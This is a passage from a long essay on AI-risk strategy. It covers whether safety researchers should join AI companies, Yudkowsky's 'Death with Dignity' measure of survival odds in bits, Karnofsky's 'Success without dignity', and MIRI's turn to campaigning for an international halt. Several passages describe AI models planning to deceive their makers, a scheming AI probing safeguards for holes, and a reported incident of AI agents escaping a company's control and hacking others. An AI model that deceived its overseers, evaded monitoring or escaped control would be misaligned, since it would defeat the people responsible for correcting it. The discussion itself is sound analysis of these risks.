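Worried people outside the company would greatly outnumber the ten inside it and could do research for them to use. If the careless company was clearly ahead, Shlegeris thought its more responsible rivals should perhaps focus on safety research it could adopt. If several companies were equally advanced, the ten should focus on keeping their own company from causing a disaster and leave general research to people elsewhere.

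He concluded that "ten is much better than zero" and that ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from their company. He did not estimate how much risk would remain.

One reader thought the scenario far overestimated how much influence ten safety researchers would have inside such a company. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind agreed, mainly because he thought almost anything useful they could do would disrupt other people's work. He said checking records afterwards might be an exception, especially if the company also got some analysis it wanted. Shah guessed that the ten would get 0.3 percent of the computing power, though they would make up 1 percent of 1,000 researchers, because the company would value their work less than other teams'. He thought they could still do useful safety work with that amount. But he expected little from ten safety researchers picked at random, and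 a defender of the scenario agreed that some of the ten would need unusual political skill.

Other readers worried that the company would shut the ten out. It might keep information within separate teams, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or use AI to run its most important project with a tiny trusted group. It might also stop the ten from publishing evidence of danger. These objections cast doubt on the claim that the ten would help "substantially", but they don't refute the claim that ten are better than none. The scenario also leaves out the harm the ten could do by making the company look responsible.

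### Joe Carlsmith joins Anthropic

Anthropic has many more than ten worried employees, but joining it raises a similar question. In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic write the document describing how its AI model, Claude, should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a double-digit probability that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He thought Anthropic might well play an important part in this, and that everyone who works there should face that possibility.

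He also made several points that a halt advocate could agree with. He wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The most promising plan he knew of was to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem. He didn't think the medical and economic benefits justified the danger. He thought the only viable excuse for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else might build it anyway, and he supported global restraint to remove that excuse.

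Carlsmith joined a leading AI company because he thought this might be the best way for him to help. His background suited the work, and after years of writing from a distance, he wanted to see for himself how such a company operates. He admitted that most of the takeover risk probably comes from models that disobey their instructions, however well written. But he thought bad instructions could be dangerous too, and that good ones might help against other threats, such as people using AI to seize power.

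He also answered several objections to working at an AI company:

| Objection | Carlsmith's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic does more harm than good | He thinks it probably does more good, but is less sure than he would like. A person can also do good inside a harmful organization |
| Worried people should work on restraining AI from outside | The world also needs to learn how to make AI safe, and staff can promote restraint from inside |
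| Anthropic already has too much of the field's safety talent | This is a real concern, and he accepts adding to it |
| Employees can't speak freely | Anthropic must approve only what he writes about his work there. If he can't write what he wants, he will have a strong reason to leave |
| Colleagues and money will distort his views | He will stay in touch with people who disagree, and try to keep his finances healthy enough to leave |
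| The public will take his joining as an endorsement | He published his reservations so that people can see how limited the endorsement is |

One reader said the post fully justified not working at Anthropic and thought Carlsmith should lobby for a treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith simply disagreed about which arguments were stronger. Much of his case depends on his feeling worse about a world without Anthropic than about the present one. Nobody can check that comparison, which, as he points out, requires imagining what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of any argument for joining that depends on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business.

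### Leaving and speaking out

By one reader's count, about six people had left OpenAI and criticized its attitude to risk on the way out by the time of Shlegeris's post. Other readers disagreed about whether these people had left in protest. One of those who left said that distrust of OpenAI's leadership had been a significant reason, but its safety policies had not. If the policies had been the reason, this person would first have tried harder to find out what security the company had and objected internally. Someone who had talked to many people who had left AI companies thought most had found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. This person usually advised staff against leaving a company with very few safety researchers, but said the argument didn't apply to Anthropic, which has many.

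A resignation letter may be weak evidence of how safe a company is. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". According to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, he was proud of his work, felt he had achieved what he hoped to, and was worried about several interconnected crises, of which AI was only one.

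Jacob Coxon was much more direct when he left Anthropic that September. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff didn't understand the stakes, while Anthropic's staff did but were "locked in a race to get there first". He urged researchers at AI companies to call for different conditions instead of keeping their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

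Nate Soares of MIRI has asked safety researchers who would prefer a global stop to say so whenever they speak publicly, if only in passing, which is a less drastic step than resigning. He argues that cheerful interviews about alignment make it seem that scientists have the problem under control. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that companies let staff talk to the media only if they trust them not to cause damaging headlines. The researcher also worried that managers might come to see safety staff as troublemakers and stop listening to them, and so preferred to raise such views inside the company. Soares answered that if a company forbids even a passing remark, its safety staff should consider leaving and say publicly why.

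Two senior Anthropic researchers have since acknowledged the danger without leaving, which goes some way toward what Soares wanted but falls short of asking governments to stop the company. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks wrote that the company's more senior employees were more concerned, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both were responding to Coxon's resignation, so it's hard to say how much of the resulting attention was due to them staying and how much to the resignation itself.

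Carlsmith had been equally open about the danger, but he hadn't signed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, which several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed. When readers of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why, he said he was unsure what kind of public support developing superintelligence should require.

### George and the weapons laboratory

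The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a very similar choice in his half of *Utilitarianism* (1973), a debate about the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health, can't find work, and the strain is harming his small children. An older colleague offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to another chemist, who will probably pursue the research more enthusiastically.

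Utilitarianism implies that George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong. He argued that a utilitarian must hold people just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which leaves no room for the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. He also thought it absurd to expect George to drop the commitments he has built his life around because other people's plans have changed which choice has the best outcome. He called this an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and their deepest convictions.

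Williams didn't think that keeping one's hands clean always comes first. In his other example, a traveler named Jim can save 19 captives by shooting a twentieth himself. If he refuses, soldiers will kill all 20. The captives are begging him to do it. Williams thought utilitarianism was probably right about Jim, though not obviously so.

A researcher who opposes the AI race but takes a job making models more capable is in much the same position as George. A safety researcher's position is different because their job is to reduce the danger, whereas the only good George could do for the world in the laboratory is to work less eagerly than his replacement. If a person has built their life around preventing an AI takeover, joining a developer may be a way of acting on that commitment. The two kinds of work can overlap, though, since Claude's character, for example, is part of what Anthropic sells.

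Williams admitted that examples like his arbitrarily limit the options. George has no other offer, but a researcher whom Anthropic wants to hire can often work for a nonprofit, a university or a government. In *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridged version of his argument, Williams also says that George isn't a public enough figure to set a precedent. Carlsmith is much better known in his field, so others may follow his example.

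### Degrees of complicity

Williams's argument is about whether to take part at all, but people can also take part to different degrees. Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin developed a theory of these degrees in a 2013 book. Their later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017), defines complicity as a causal or potentially causal secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out the wrong together are not merely complicit, because each is fully responsible for it.

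According to Hugo Slim's review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, the book opens with a young soldier in a war zone asking Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, and later wondered whether this had made her complicit. Like a minimal safety plan, her answer might reduce the damage from a wrong she couldn't stop, but someone could take it as permission.

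*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula for blame:

blame = *R* × *B* × *C* + *R* × *S*.

Here *R* is responsibility, which depends on whether the contributor acts voluntarily and knows they are contributing to something wrong. *B* is how bad the main wrong is. *C* is the size of the contribution, including how central it is, how close it is to the harm, and whether it is reversible. *S* is how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

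Suppose the wrong is exposing everyone to a large risk of AI takeover, and each factor is scored from 0 to 1. The scores here are invented. *R* and *B* are both 1 for well-informed staff who could work elsewhere. An engineer who makes models more capable and wants the company to win might score 0.3 for contribution and 0.5 for shared purpose, which gives 0.8. A safety researcher who would rather everyone stopped might score 0.05 for contribution and 0 for shared purpose, which gives 0.05. But a safety researcher who wants their own company to win the race, because they trust it more than its rivals, partly shares its purpose and so bears more blame.

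The formula is crude because its second term leaves out how bad the wrong is. Taken literally, it adds as much blame for sharing a wrongdoer's purpose in a petty theft as in a massacre. It is more useful as a list of questions than as a measure of guilt.

A positive score doesn't mean a person should have refused. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply the theory to doctors at fertility clinics that push unproven treatments. They argue that complicity is always blameworthy to some extent, but that other considerations can outweigh the blame. A complicit doctor owes a meaningful moral response, such as challenging the practice, reducing their part in it, or openly explaining why they take part while raising concerns. Carlsmith's post and Hubinger's statement are responses of this kind. A safety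 researcher who expects a catastrophe but lets the public believe otherwise has a much weaker defense.

### Who would take the job instead

Taking a job can still make a person complicit even if refusing it would achieve nothing because someone else would do it. *An ethical defense of safer supply* describes Gregory Mellema's view that a person who knowingly sells a murderer a gun is complicit even if the murderer could have bought one elsewhere. On Lepora and Goodin's account, a person's contribution can be less central if they are replaceable, but it is still a contribution.

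Replaceability matters more to the question of how joining would change the risk. The table gives invented cases, measured in arbitrary units of takeover risk. Positive numbers mean more danger.

| Case | If the researcher joins | If the researcher refuses | Difference made by joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant researcher in a job like George's, keener substitute certain | +3 | +5 | −2 |
| The same, but only a 50% chance of a substitute | +3 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
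| Unusually gifted engineer, ordinary substitute certain | +6 | +5 | +1 |
| Safety researcher, slightly worse substitute certain | −4 | −3 | −1 |
| Safety researcher, company would leave the post empty | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Safety researcher whose fame reassures officials, slightly worse substitute certain | −2 | −3 | +1 |

In the first two cases, the reluctant researcher should join only if the chance of a keener substitute is above 60 percent. George's colleague says the substitute is certain, but a company short of skilled people may not have one. The gifted engineer does harm even though someone else would certainly take the job, because the substitute would be worse at building dangerous AI. Being more worried than the substitute doesn't help unless it changes what the engineer does at work.

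If someone else would have taken a safety researcher's job, the researcher deserves less credit for the good it does as well as less blame for the harm. A researcher who removes four units of risk, when a replacement would have removed three, makes a difference of only one. It is inconsistent to excuse the harm because somebody else would have done it and then claim all the good. The case for joining is therefore much better at Shlegeris's careless company, which might not replace its ten safety staff, than at Anthropic.

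The table also leaves out what the researcher would do instead. If the safety researcher in the fourth case could remove two units of risk by working for a nonprofit, refusing would be better. Carlsmith said that much of his uncertainty was about such forgone alternatives. The substitute also has to leave another job, so a full calculation would follow a chain of job changes.

A company that can easily replace one safety researcher may find it impossible to replace all of them at once. Soares thinks policymakers would take notice if all alignment researchers resigned together over the danger of the race. The Google DeepMind researcher doubted this would damage the companies so much. The companies also employ many people who train models to do what users want. Most of these people wouldn't resign, and the companies could tell policymakers that their work was alignment work.

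Carlsmith considered a similar argument about whole companies, that Anthropic should stop because it should do what it wants every company to do. He rejected it because some developers seem determined to continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's example wouldn't influence them.

### Pay, shares and colleagues

People with job offers have an incentive to believe that whoever took the job instead would be worse. Readers of Carlsmith's post were especially concerned about shares in the company, which make up a large part of an AI researcher's pay. One reader estimated that Anthropic offers mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000. If an employee held $5 million in shares that would lose 80 percent of their value if the company left the AI race, the employee would lose $4 million if the company followed their recommendation to leave.

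One reader thought that anyone who helps judge whether a model is safe should refuse shares. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but planned to accept the shares for now. He wanted to be able to donate money, but also to have security, help his family and fund his own projects. He said he would keep reviewing the decision and might give them up later.

Another Anthropic employee, who had legally committed half of their shares to charity, hardly ever thought about the shares when arguing for measures that would cost the company money. They felt more pressure from colleagues and from having a secure, prestigious job. A reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Refusing shares would remove only the financial part of the bias. Another reader thought employees should also have an explicit plan for resisting the influence of the people around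 them. Halt advocates face social pressure too, but much less money depends on what they conclude.

Employees might benefit from writing down in advance what would make them leave. Holden Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, has said that if he ran an AI company and had an AI capable of unlimited harm, he would stop once he saw concrete signs that it wanted to do harm. If he couldn't tell what it wanted, his decision would depend on whether stopping would persuade governments or other companies to act. The first condition is fairly clear, but the second requires a political judgment, and someone whose wealth depends on continuing may find it easy to decide that stopping would achieve nothing.

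### If only the careless remain

Defenders of joining reply that if everyone who worries about AI takeover refuses to work for developers, only people who don't worry will build the technology. Nobody inside would propose the monitoring, notice that a test was misleading, or warn the public with first-hand knowledge. This reply is strongest where cautious people are scarce. It assumes they can change what the company does, or at least report it, and some of the ten might be able to do neither.

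A whole company can use the same reply to justify staying in the race. Greenblatt and Larsen discuss an alternative in their roadmap for Plan C, where a responsible leading company has only a few months to spare. It could stop making its models more capable, let its rivals overtake it, and put everything into safety research for them to use. This would also show governments that it was seriously worried. The rivals might not use the research properly, which is an argument for staying in the race, but Greenblatt and Larsen warn that a company may find this argument convincing because it is self-serving.

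They doubt that any chief executive would agree to withdraw, but they find it quite plausible that withdrawal will in hindsight seem "obviously morally correct". They compare withdrawing to refusing to take part in the Holocaust, which was right even though the Nazis would have found someone less scrupulous to replace anyone who refused.

The comparison fits a company that builds superintelligence better than it fits a person who tries to make it safer. Slim's review mentions Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust. Lepora and Goodin conclude that complicity is sometimes the best option in a bad situation. But unlike Schindler, who could see whom he was protecting, a safety researcher may never find out whether their work made a takeover less likely or only helped the company continue.

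## Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" and maximizing the odds of survival

On April 1, 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of MIRI, published his "Death with Dignity" post for safety researchers who had almost lost hope that their work helps. He announced that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard, and that people should therefore help it "die with slightly more dignity". But he defined dignity as progress toward survival, so he was asking for much more effort than the title suggests. His definition is also awkward for people who want to halt AI development, because even a very weak safety plan earns some credit under it.

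### How serious the post was

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls the post "ostensibly an April Fool's Day joke". When an imaginary reader in the post asks whether it is a joke, Yudkowsky answers "of course", then adds that it is a preview of what he might need to say later if matters got that desperate. He almost certainly meant most of the post. In late 2021 he had already called the situation "incredibly grim" and written that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

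Yudkowsky was pessimistic about companies as well as technology. He imagined a researcher at DeepMind finding signs inside a half-trained model that it might be planning to deceive its makers. The managers ask what to do, and nobody knows how to build a model that wouldn't. They carry on because the evidence is uncertain and other companies are close behind. Holden Karnofsky's 2026 account of the grey zone, where a company can neither show that its model is safe nor convince anyone that it is dangerous, is similar. Yudkowsky also thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

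Even so, he thought it would be more dignified if somebody had warned the managers, and more dignified still if a company tried an alignment scheme that seemed to have a 0.1 percent chance of success instead of zero.

### Dignity in bits

Yudkowsky measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. If *p* is the chance that humanity survives, the log odds are

log₂[*p* / (1 − *p*)].

The fraction inside the brackets is the odds of survival. When *p* is 50 percent, the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is 0. When *p* is 66.7 percent, the odds are 2 to 1 and the logarithm is 1. Each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit.

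A 0.1 percent chance means odds of 1 to 999, or −9.96 bits. A 0.2 percent chance means odds of 1 to 499, or −8.96 bits. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 percent therefore adds about one bit, as does going from 50 to 66.7 percent, although the first step adds 0.1 percentage points and the second adds 16.7.

| Chance of survival | Log odds, in bits | Chance after gaining one bit | Percentage points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
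| 0.1% | −10.0 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | −6.6 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | −3.2 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

A graph of the probability of survival against bits is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends. Yudkowsky thought humanity was so near the bottom that doubling its chances would take them "from 0% to 0%", which people find it hard to work for. Measured in bits, the same improvement is a visible gain. Enough such gains would take humanity to the steep part of the curve, although he told readers not to get their hopes up.

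Measuring progress in bits can also help people agree about it when they disagree about the danger. One commenter compared alignment to opening a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Discovering one digit is worth log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Someone who thinks the lock has three dials then believes 6.6 bits remain, and someone who thinks it has ten believes almost 30 remain, but they agree that the digit was worth about 3.3 bits.

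A less pessimistic commenter disliked most of Yudkowsky's wording but liked the measure because optimists and pessimists would get similar results when using it to judge progress. If researchers made a major breakthrough, an optimist's estimate of the risk might fall from 20 to 10 percent, while Yudkowsky's might fall from 99 to 98. Measured in bits of log odds, the optimist's gain would be about 1.2 and Yudkowsky's about 1.0, even though only the optimist's estimate of the risk had halved.

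This agreement is not guaranteed. If survival depends on one insight that nobody is looking for, a pessimist may think that a popular research program adds no bits.

### When more bits mean less survival

Maximizing bits and maximizing the probability of survival lead to the same choice between projects whose effects are known. Log odds rise whenever the probability rises, so a project that raises the probability of survival from 10 to 15 percent beats one that raises it from 10 to 12 percent on either measure.

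The two goals can conflict when someone averages bits over several possible outcomes. The first two rows of this table are a commenter's example, and the last two are an invented one in which survival is likely.

| Option | Overall chance of survival | Average log odds |
|---|---|---|
| A certain 0.5% chance | 0.5% | −7.6 bits |
| Even odds of a 0.1% or a 1% chance | 0.55% | −8.3 bits |
| A certain 90% chance | 90% | 3.2 bits |
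| Even odds of an 80% or a 99% chance | 89.5% | 4.3 bits |

In both pairs, the option with more bits on average gives humanity a lower chance of survival. Averaging bits makes people too cautious when survival is unlikely and too willing to gamble when it is likely. The commenter noticed that it could also give people a reason to avoid learning the truth. If humanity's chance is either 0.1 or 1 percent, learning which one is correct lowers the average by 0.8 bits, even though the discovery itself causes no deaths.

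Another conflict arises when people don't know how hard alignment is. Suppose the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1 percent, because alignment is nearly hopeless, or 50 percent, because it is fairly manageable. One project adds one bit only if alignment is nearly hopeless, and another adds half a bit only if it is manageable. The first project is worth twice as many bits on average, but it raises the overall chance of survival only from 25.05 to 25.1 percent, while the second raises it to 29.3 percent. A pessimist who might be wrong should therefore put a lot of weight on work that would help if alignment is manageable.

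People can avoid both problems by averaging the probabilities before converting to bits. But then the bits add nothing to the decision and are mainly useful for motivating people and describing progress.

One reply in the discussion defended bits as a short-term guide. A gambler who expects many more chances to bet shouldn't stake everything on a 51 percent chance of doubling their money, because going bankrupt would rule out the later bets. Similarly, someone who expects many chances to improve humanity's odds should collect small gains rather than risk ruin for a large one. This is a reasonable argument against reckless gambles, but it weakens as fewer chances remain, and a company about to hand over its research to AI may not have many left.

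### What dignity forbids

Yudkowsky spent much of the post on mistakes that desperate people make. One is to reason that everyone will die unless a certain scheme works, so they may as well assume it will. He replied that people rarely stop at one such assumption. When they meet another unpleasant fact, they assume that away too, and soon they are planning for a world that is nothing like the real one. If three independent assumptions each have a 10 percent chance of being true, the plan has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting reality. He thought that if humanity survived, it would be because people had kept facing their actual situation and were ready to use unexpected luck.

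Minimal plans partly pass this test. Hobbhahn's assumption that nobody will stop racing is unpleasant, so planning around it is not wishful thinking. But his plan also requires that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research is not successfully scheming. He presented this as something the developer must achieve, but a reader who takes it for granted makes the mistake Yudkowsky described.

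Yudkowsky also rejected lying to keep people calm or to win resources. If an unexpected hope appeared, people who had told comforting lies would need to persuade everyone to act on the truth, but they would have little credibility. He thought people should talk openly about the danger even if some listeners reacted badly. By this standard, a plan that includes its author's estimate of the remaining risk is better than one with identical precautions that leaves it out.

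Yudkowsky also argued firmly against desperate schemes, which he thought usually do harm and take people and money away from more realistic work. Someone who says "we're all doomed anyway" can dismiss any objection, including the objection that the scheme would make things worse. He compared such schemes to robbing a bank to give the money to the poor. People who count only the help to the poor miss the damage to trust and to the causes they support.

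### Playing to win

Many readers disliked the word "dying" more than the strategy. One said that aiming at dignity amounted to giving up. Another said that the post, along with a technical report on alignment, had finally convinced them to try to solve the problem. These two anecdotes show only that the same message can discourage one person and motivate another.

Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, kept Yudkowsky's strategy but wanted a different attitude. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a card that could still save a losing player. A good player works out which draws would allow a win and plays as if one of them will come, however unlikely. Ladish found this attitude much more motivating because the player knows the odds but still tries to win. He also reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after repeatedly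 hearing from Yudkowsky that every plan would fail.

Critics replied that a card player knows what is in the deck, while people working on AI risk don't know all their outs and may mistake something else for one. Somebody who believes only one desperate plan can save the world might act on it and ruin chances they never noticed. One commenter imagined a hundred people each playing to a different out and getting in one another's way.

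Ladish had warned against betting on convenient assumptions, and he thought a shortage of people looking for good plans was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. A critic agreed that the post would probably help most readers, but pointed out that damaging the world is much easier than saving it, so the harm done by a few people who drew the wrong lesson could outweigh the benefit from everyone else.

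Ladish's most useful point for minimal plans is that people can work on one necessary part of a solution before anybody has the rest. For instance, protecting a model from theft won't align superintelligence, but it may be necessary for any plan that does. Working on one part doesn't mean assuming that the others will appear.

### Karnofsky's "Success without dignity"

Karnofsky disagreed with Yudkowsky about the odds. In his 2023 post "Success without dignity", he argued that humanity had a more than 10 percent chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the field hardly grew and nobody had a surprising new insight. At 10 percent, one more bit adds 8 percentage points of survival, so he thought almost any improvement was worth making. He said he did not want anyone to relax.

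He described how this might happen in two stages. Developers first need AI systems of roughly human ability that they can trust. Training on human writing might give a model a good grasp of what its supervisors want, and a little further training might be enough to make it act accordingly. Developers could also train some models to report dangers in others, and search for situations in which a model misbehaves. He thought this could work without a breakthrough, given some luck.

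The second stage deals with more powerful systems and less careful developers. Large numbers of trustworthy AI systems could do alignment research, find security holes, or convince governments to act by demonstrating the danger. Karnofsky thought it might be enough for one of these efforts to succeed.

He considered three main reasons why this picture might be hopeless:

- AI might go far beyond human ability before anyone can use human-level systems for safety work.
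- Even human-level systems might naturally develop dangerous ambitions.
- A few misaligned systems might do enormous damage that a much larger number of aligned ones can't prevent.

He thought each was less than 50 percent likely. But if each had an independent 40 percent chance of being true, there would be a 78 percent chance that at least one was. That would leave a 22 percent chance that none was, which is compatible with his claim of more than 10 percent but gives little reason for confidence.

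Karnofsky compared an imperfect response to AI with a mosquito net full of holes. A person under such a net may still avoid malaria. The comparison is a fair reply to someone who thinks failure is certain. But a scheming AI might search for the holes, which a mosquito doesn't do, and Yudkowsky's main worry is about systems clever enough to find them.

### What a pessimist can still object to

Yudkowsky's measure makes it much harder to dismiss minimal plans as worthless. A plan that raises the chance of survival from 1 to 1.4 percent adds half a bit of dignity, even if a pessimist finds the remaining danger intolerable. Yudkowsky explicitly credited hopeless-looking schemes with some dignity, and he later supported companies publishing plans he disagreed with. To oppose a plan on his terms, a pessimist has to argue that it doesn't help at all, or that it lowers the odds of survival in other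 ways by more than it raises them.

The most likely costs are false comfort and a lower chance of a halt. Suppose a pessimist thinks humanity has an 80 percent chance of survival with a halt and a 1 percent chance without one, and that a halt has a 5 percent chance of happening. The overall chance of survival is

0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 1% = 4.95%.

A minimal plan that adds half a bit to the log odds of survival without a halt raises the overall chance of survival to 5.3 percent. But if the plan also reassures enough people to reduce the chance of a halt from 5 to 4 percent, the overall chance of survival falls to 4.6 percent. Even a drop of half a percentage point in the chance of a halt would cancel the benefit.

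An optimist who thinks humanity has a 70 percent chance without a halt would reach the opposite conclusion. The same half bit raises that chance to 76.7 percent. On this estimate, survival without a halt is so likely that the plan would be worth having even if it eliminated any chance of a halt. The optimist and the pessimist can agree on how many bits the plan adds and how much it reduces support for a halt, and still disagree about whether to publish it.

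The numbers are invented, and the pessimist's case depends both on the unproven loss of support and on a halt having a real chance. If nobody will ever agree to a halt, a minimal plan can't make one less likely. MIRI's change of strategy matters here because MIRI came to believe that a halt was a better hope than alignment research.

### How MIRI came to campaign for a halt

MIRI began in 2000 with the aim of building smarter-than-human AI sooner. Its founders assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided within a few years that this was wrong, and the organization turned to alignment. It worked on the underlying mathematics, then in 2017 added a more engineering-heavy research program. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the newer program had "largely failed".

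MIRI spent the next two years looking for better ideas. Its leaders still had much more hope for a technical solution than for an international agreement. Two things changed their minds in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of them had expected, which suggested there was less time for research. The public and policymakers were also more willing to listen. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Later that year, the Senate majority leader opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

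In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI prioritized policy and communication over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* describes its leaders as having become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to stop. Even so, MIRI says in the strategy update that policy work seems very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other known plan seems even less likely to. People who propose minimal plans make the same kind of comparative claim, and MIRI is as open as Shlegeris about the chance of failure.

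One person at MIRI recorded a dissent in the update, arguing that research remained MIRI's real strength and that evidence aimed at AI companies and government scientists would achieve more in the short term than public argument. An outside reader predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical work. This is the reverse of the halt advocates' complaint, since it implies that campaigning for a halt gets in the way of making AI safer. There is no more evidence for it than for the original complaint.

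MIRI cut back its older research. In the discussion of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), a MIRI staff member explained that the organization's leaders no longer had enough hope in agent foundations, its mathematical work on how goal-directed systems reason, to keep supporting it. MIRI still sponsored some alignment research but focused mainly on making a halt more likely. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) names policymakers as the main audience and already asks for the off switch that became the focus of MIRI's 2025 research agenda.

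The biggest product of the new strategy was Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Yudkowsky accepted in an interview that sounding alarmist might put some people off, but said somebody "just has to say what's actually happening" (Albergotti, 2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*). He had defended plain speech in much the same way in 2022, but by 2025 he was addressing the public and thought it might respond.

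A year after the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, celebrated "still being alive and fighting" by giving away a thousand electronic copies. They also reviewed a year in which AI agents escaped from OpenAI's control and hacked other companies. The mood is more combative than in 2022, though not cheerful. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. That estimate is terrible, but it leaves far more room for action than a chance of survival that rounds to zero.

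MIRI now says that survival depends on delaying superintelligence "for as long as necessary", and its governance team has drafted an international agreement to do so. In November 2026 it launched an advertising campaign centered on the complaint that the public never agreed to the risks AI companies are taking, with cinema ads and outdoor posters planned in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, LessWrong user rcc (2026) supported the effort but thought its video would convince few newcomers because it doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it would kill anyone.

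## The campaign for an international halt and second-best plans

Campaigners for a halt agree on the aim but have settled few of the details. The demand in the Future of Life Institute's October 22, 2025 statement is one sentence long, whereas the agreement that MIRI's governance team drafted specifies how many chips anyone may keep outside a monitored building. Minimal plans could hurt this campaign if officials accept them as a substitute for a halt, or help it if people who start with small precautions come to see that they need bigger ones.

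### A petition, two camps and a draft treaty

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* proposes a ban that would end only with both scientific consensus on safety and public support. The ban could therefore continue after the alignment problem was solved if the public still objected. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 collected by the campaign group Ekō, which ran the same petition.

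The signatories are politically diverse. The Future of Life Institute lists eight Nobel laureates, AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. This breadth makes a halt hard to dismiss as the cause of a few pessimists. But most people give up nothing by signing, and the signatories have not agreed on how to enforce a ban.

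Tegmark thought it useful that the statement divided people. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed an earlier statement, on extinction risk, in 2023 alongside people who wanted to stop them. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, he wrote that the racing camp, which argues that superintelligence is inevitable, tends to favor voluntary commitments, while the other camp wants binding standards like those for medicines, which companies can't sell until independent experts have approved them.

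Several readers objected that the title pushed people to join a side instead of examining a belief. Another reader defended the post for breaking up an alliance between people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, and people who don't. An OpenAI employee wouldn't sign the statement because they thought "superintelligence" was too vague a term to base a law on and expected a ban to drive development into secret projects. Someone who had signed the 2023 statement wouldn't sign this one. They liked its demand for scientific consensus but not its demand for public support, because the public has opposed many things that turned out well.

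Tegmark responded to the charge of vagueness by arguing that lawmakers can settle definitions once they have the political will to act. He pointed out that people agreed on the need to ban child pornography before experts worked out the exact wording. This is a good defense of a petition, but rival governments can't verify compliance with a ban without knowing what it covers.

Scher and colleagues detail an agreement that would limit the ingredients of AI development, mainly the number of arithmetic operations used in training, rather than try to measure intelligence. It would start with the United States and China and expand to as many countries as possible.

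| Subject | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Smaller training runs | Unrestricted |
| Chips | No more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites |
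| Research | A ban on work that advances general AI or undermines verification, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars |
| Enforcement | Diplomacy and sanctions first, then other ways of disrupting a project |
| Possible conditions for ending the halt | Years of success in alignment research, consensus that the methods work, controls on misuse, and a cautious project under global monitoring |

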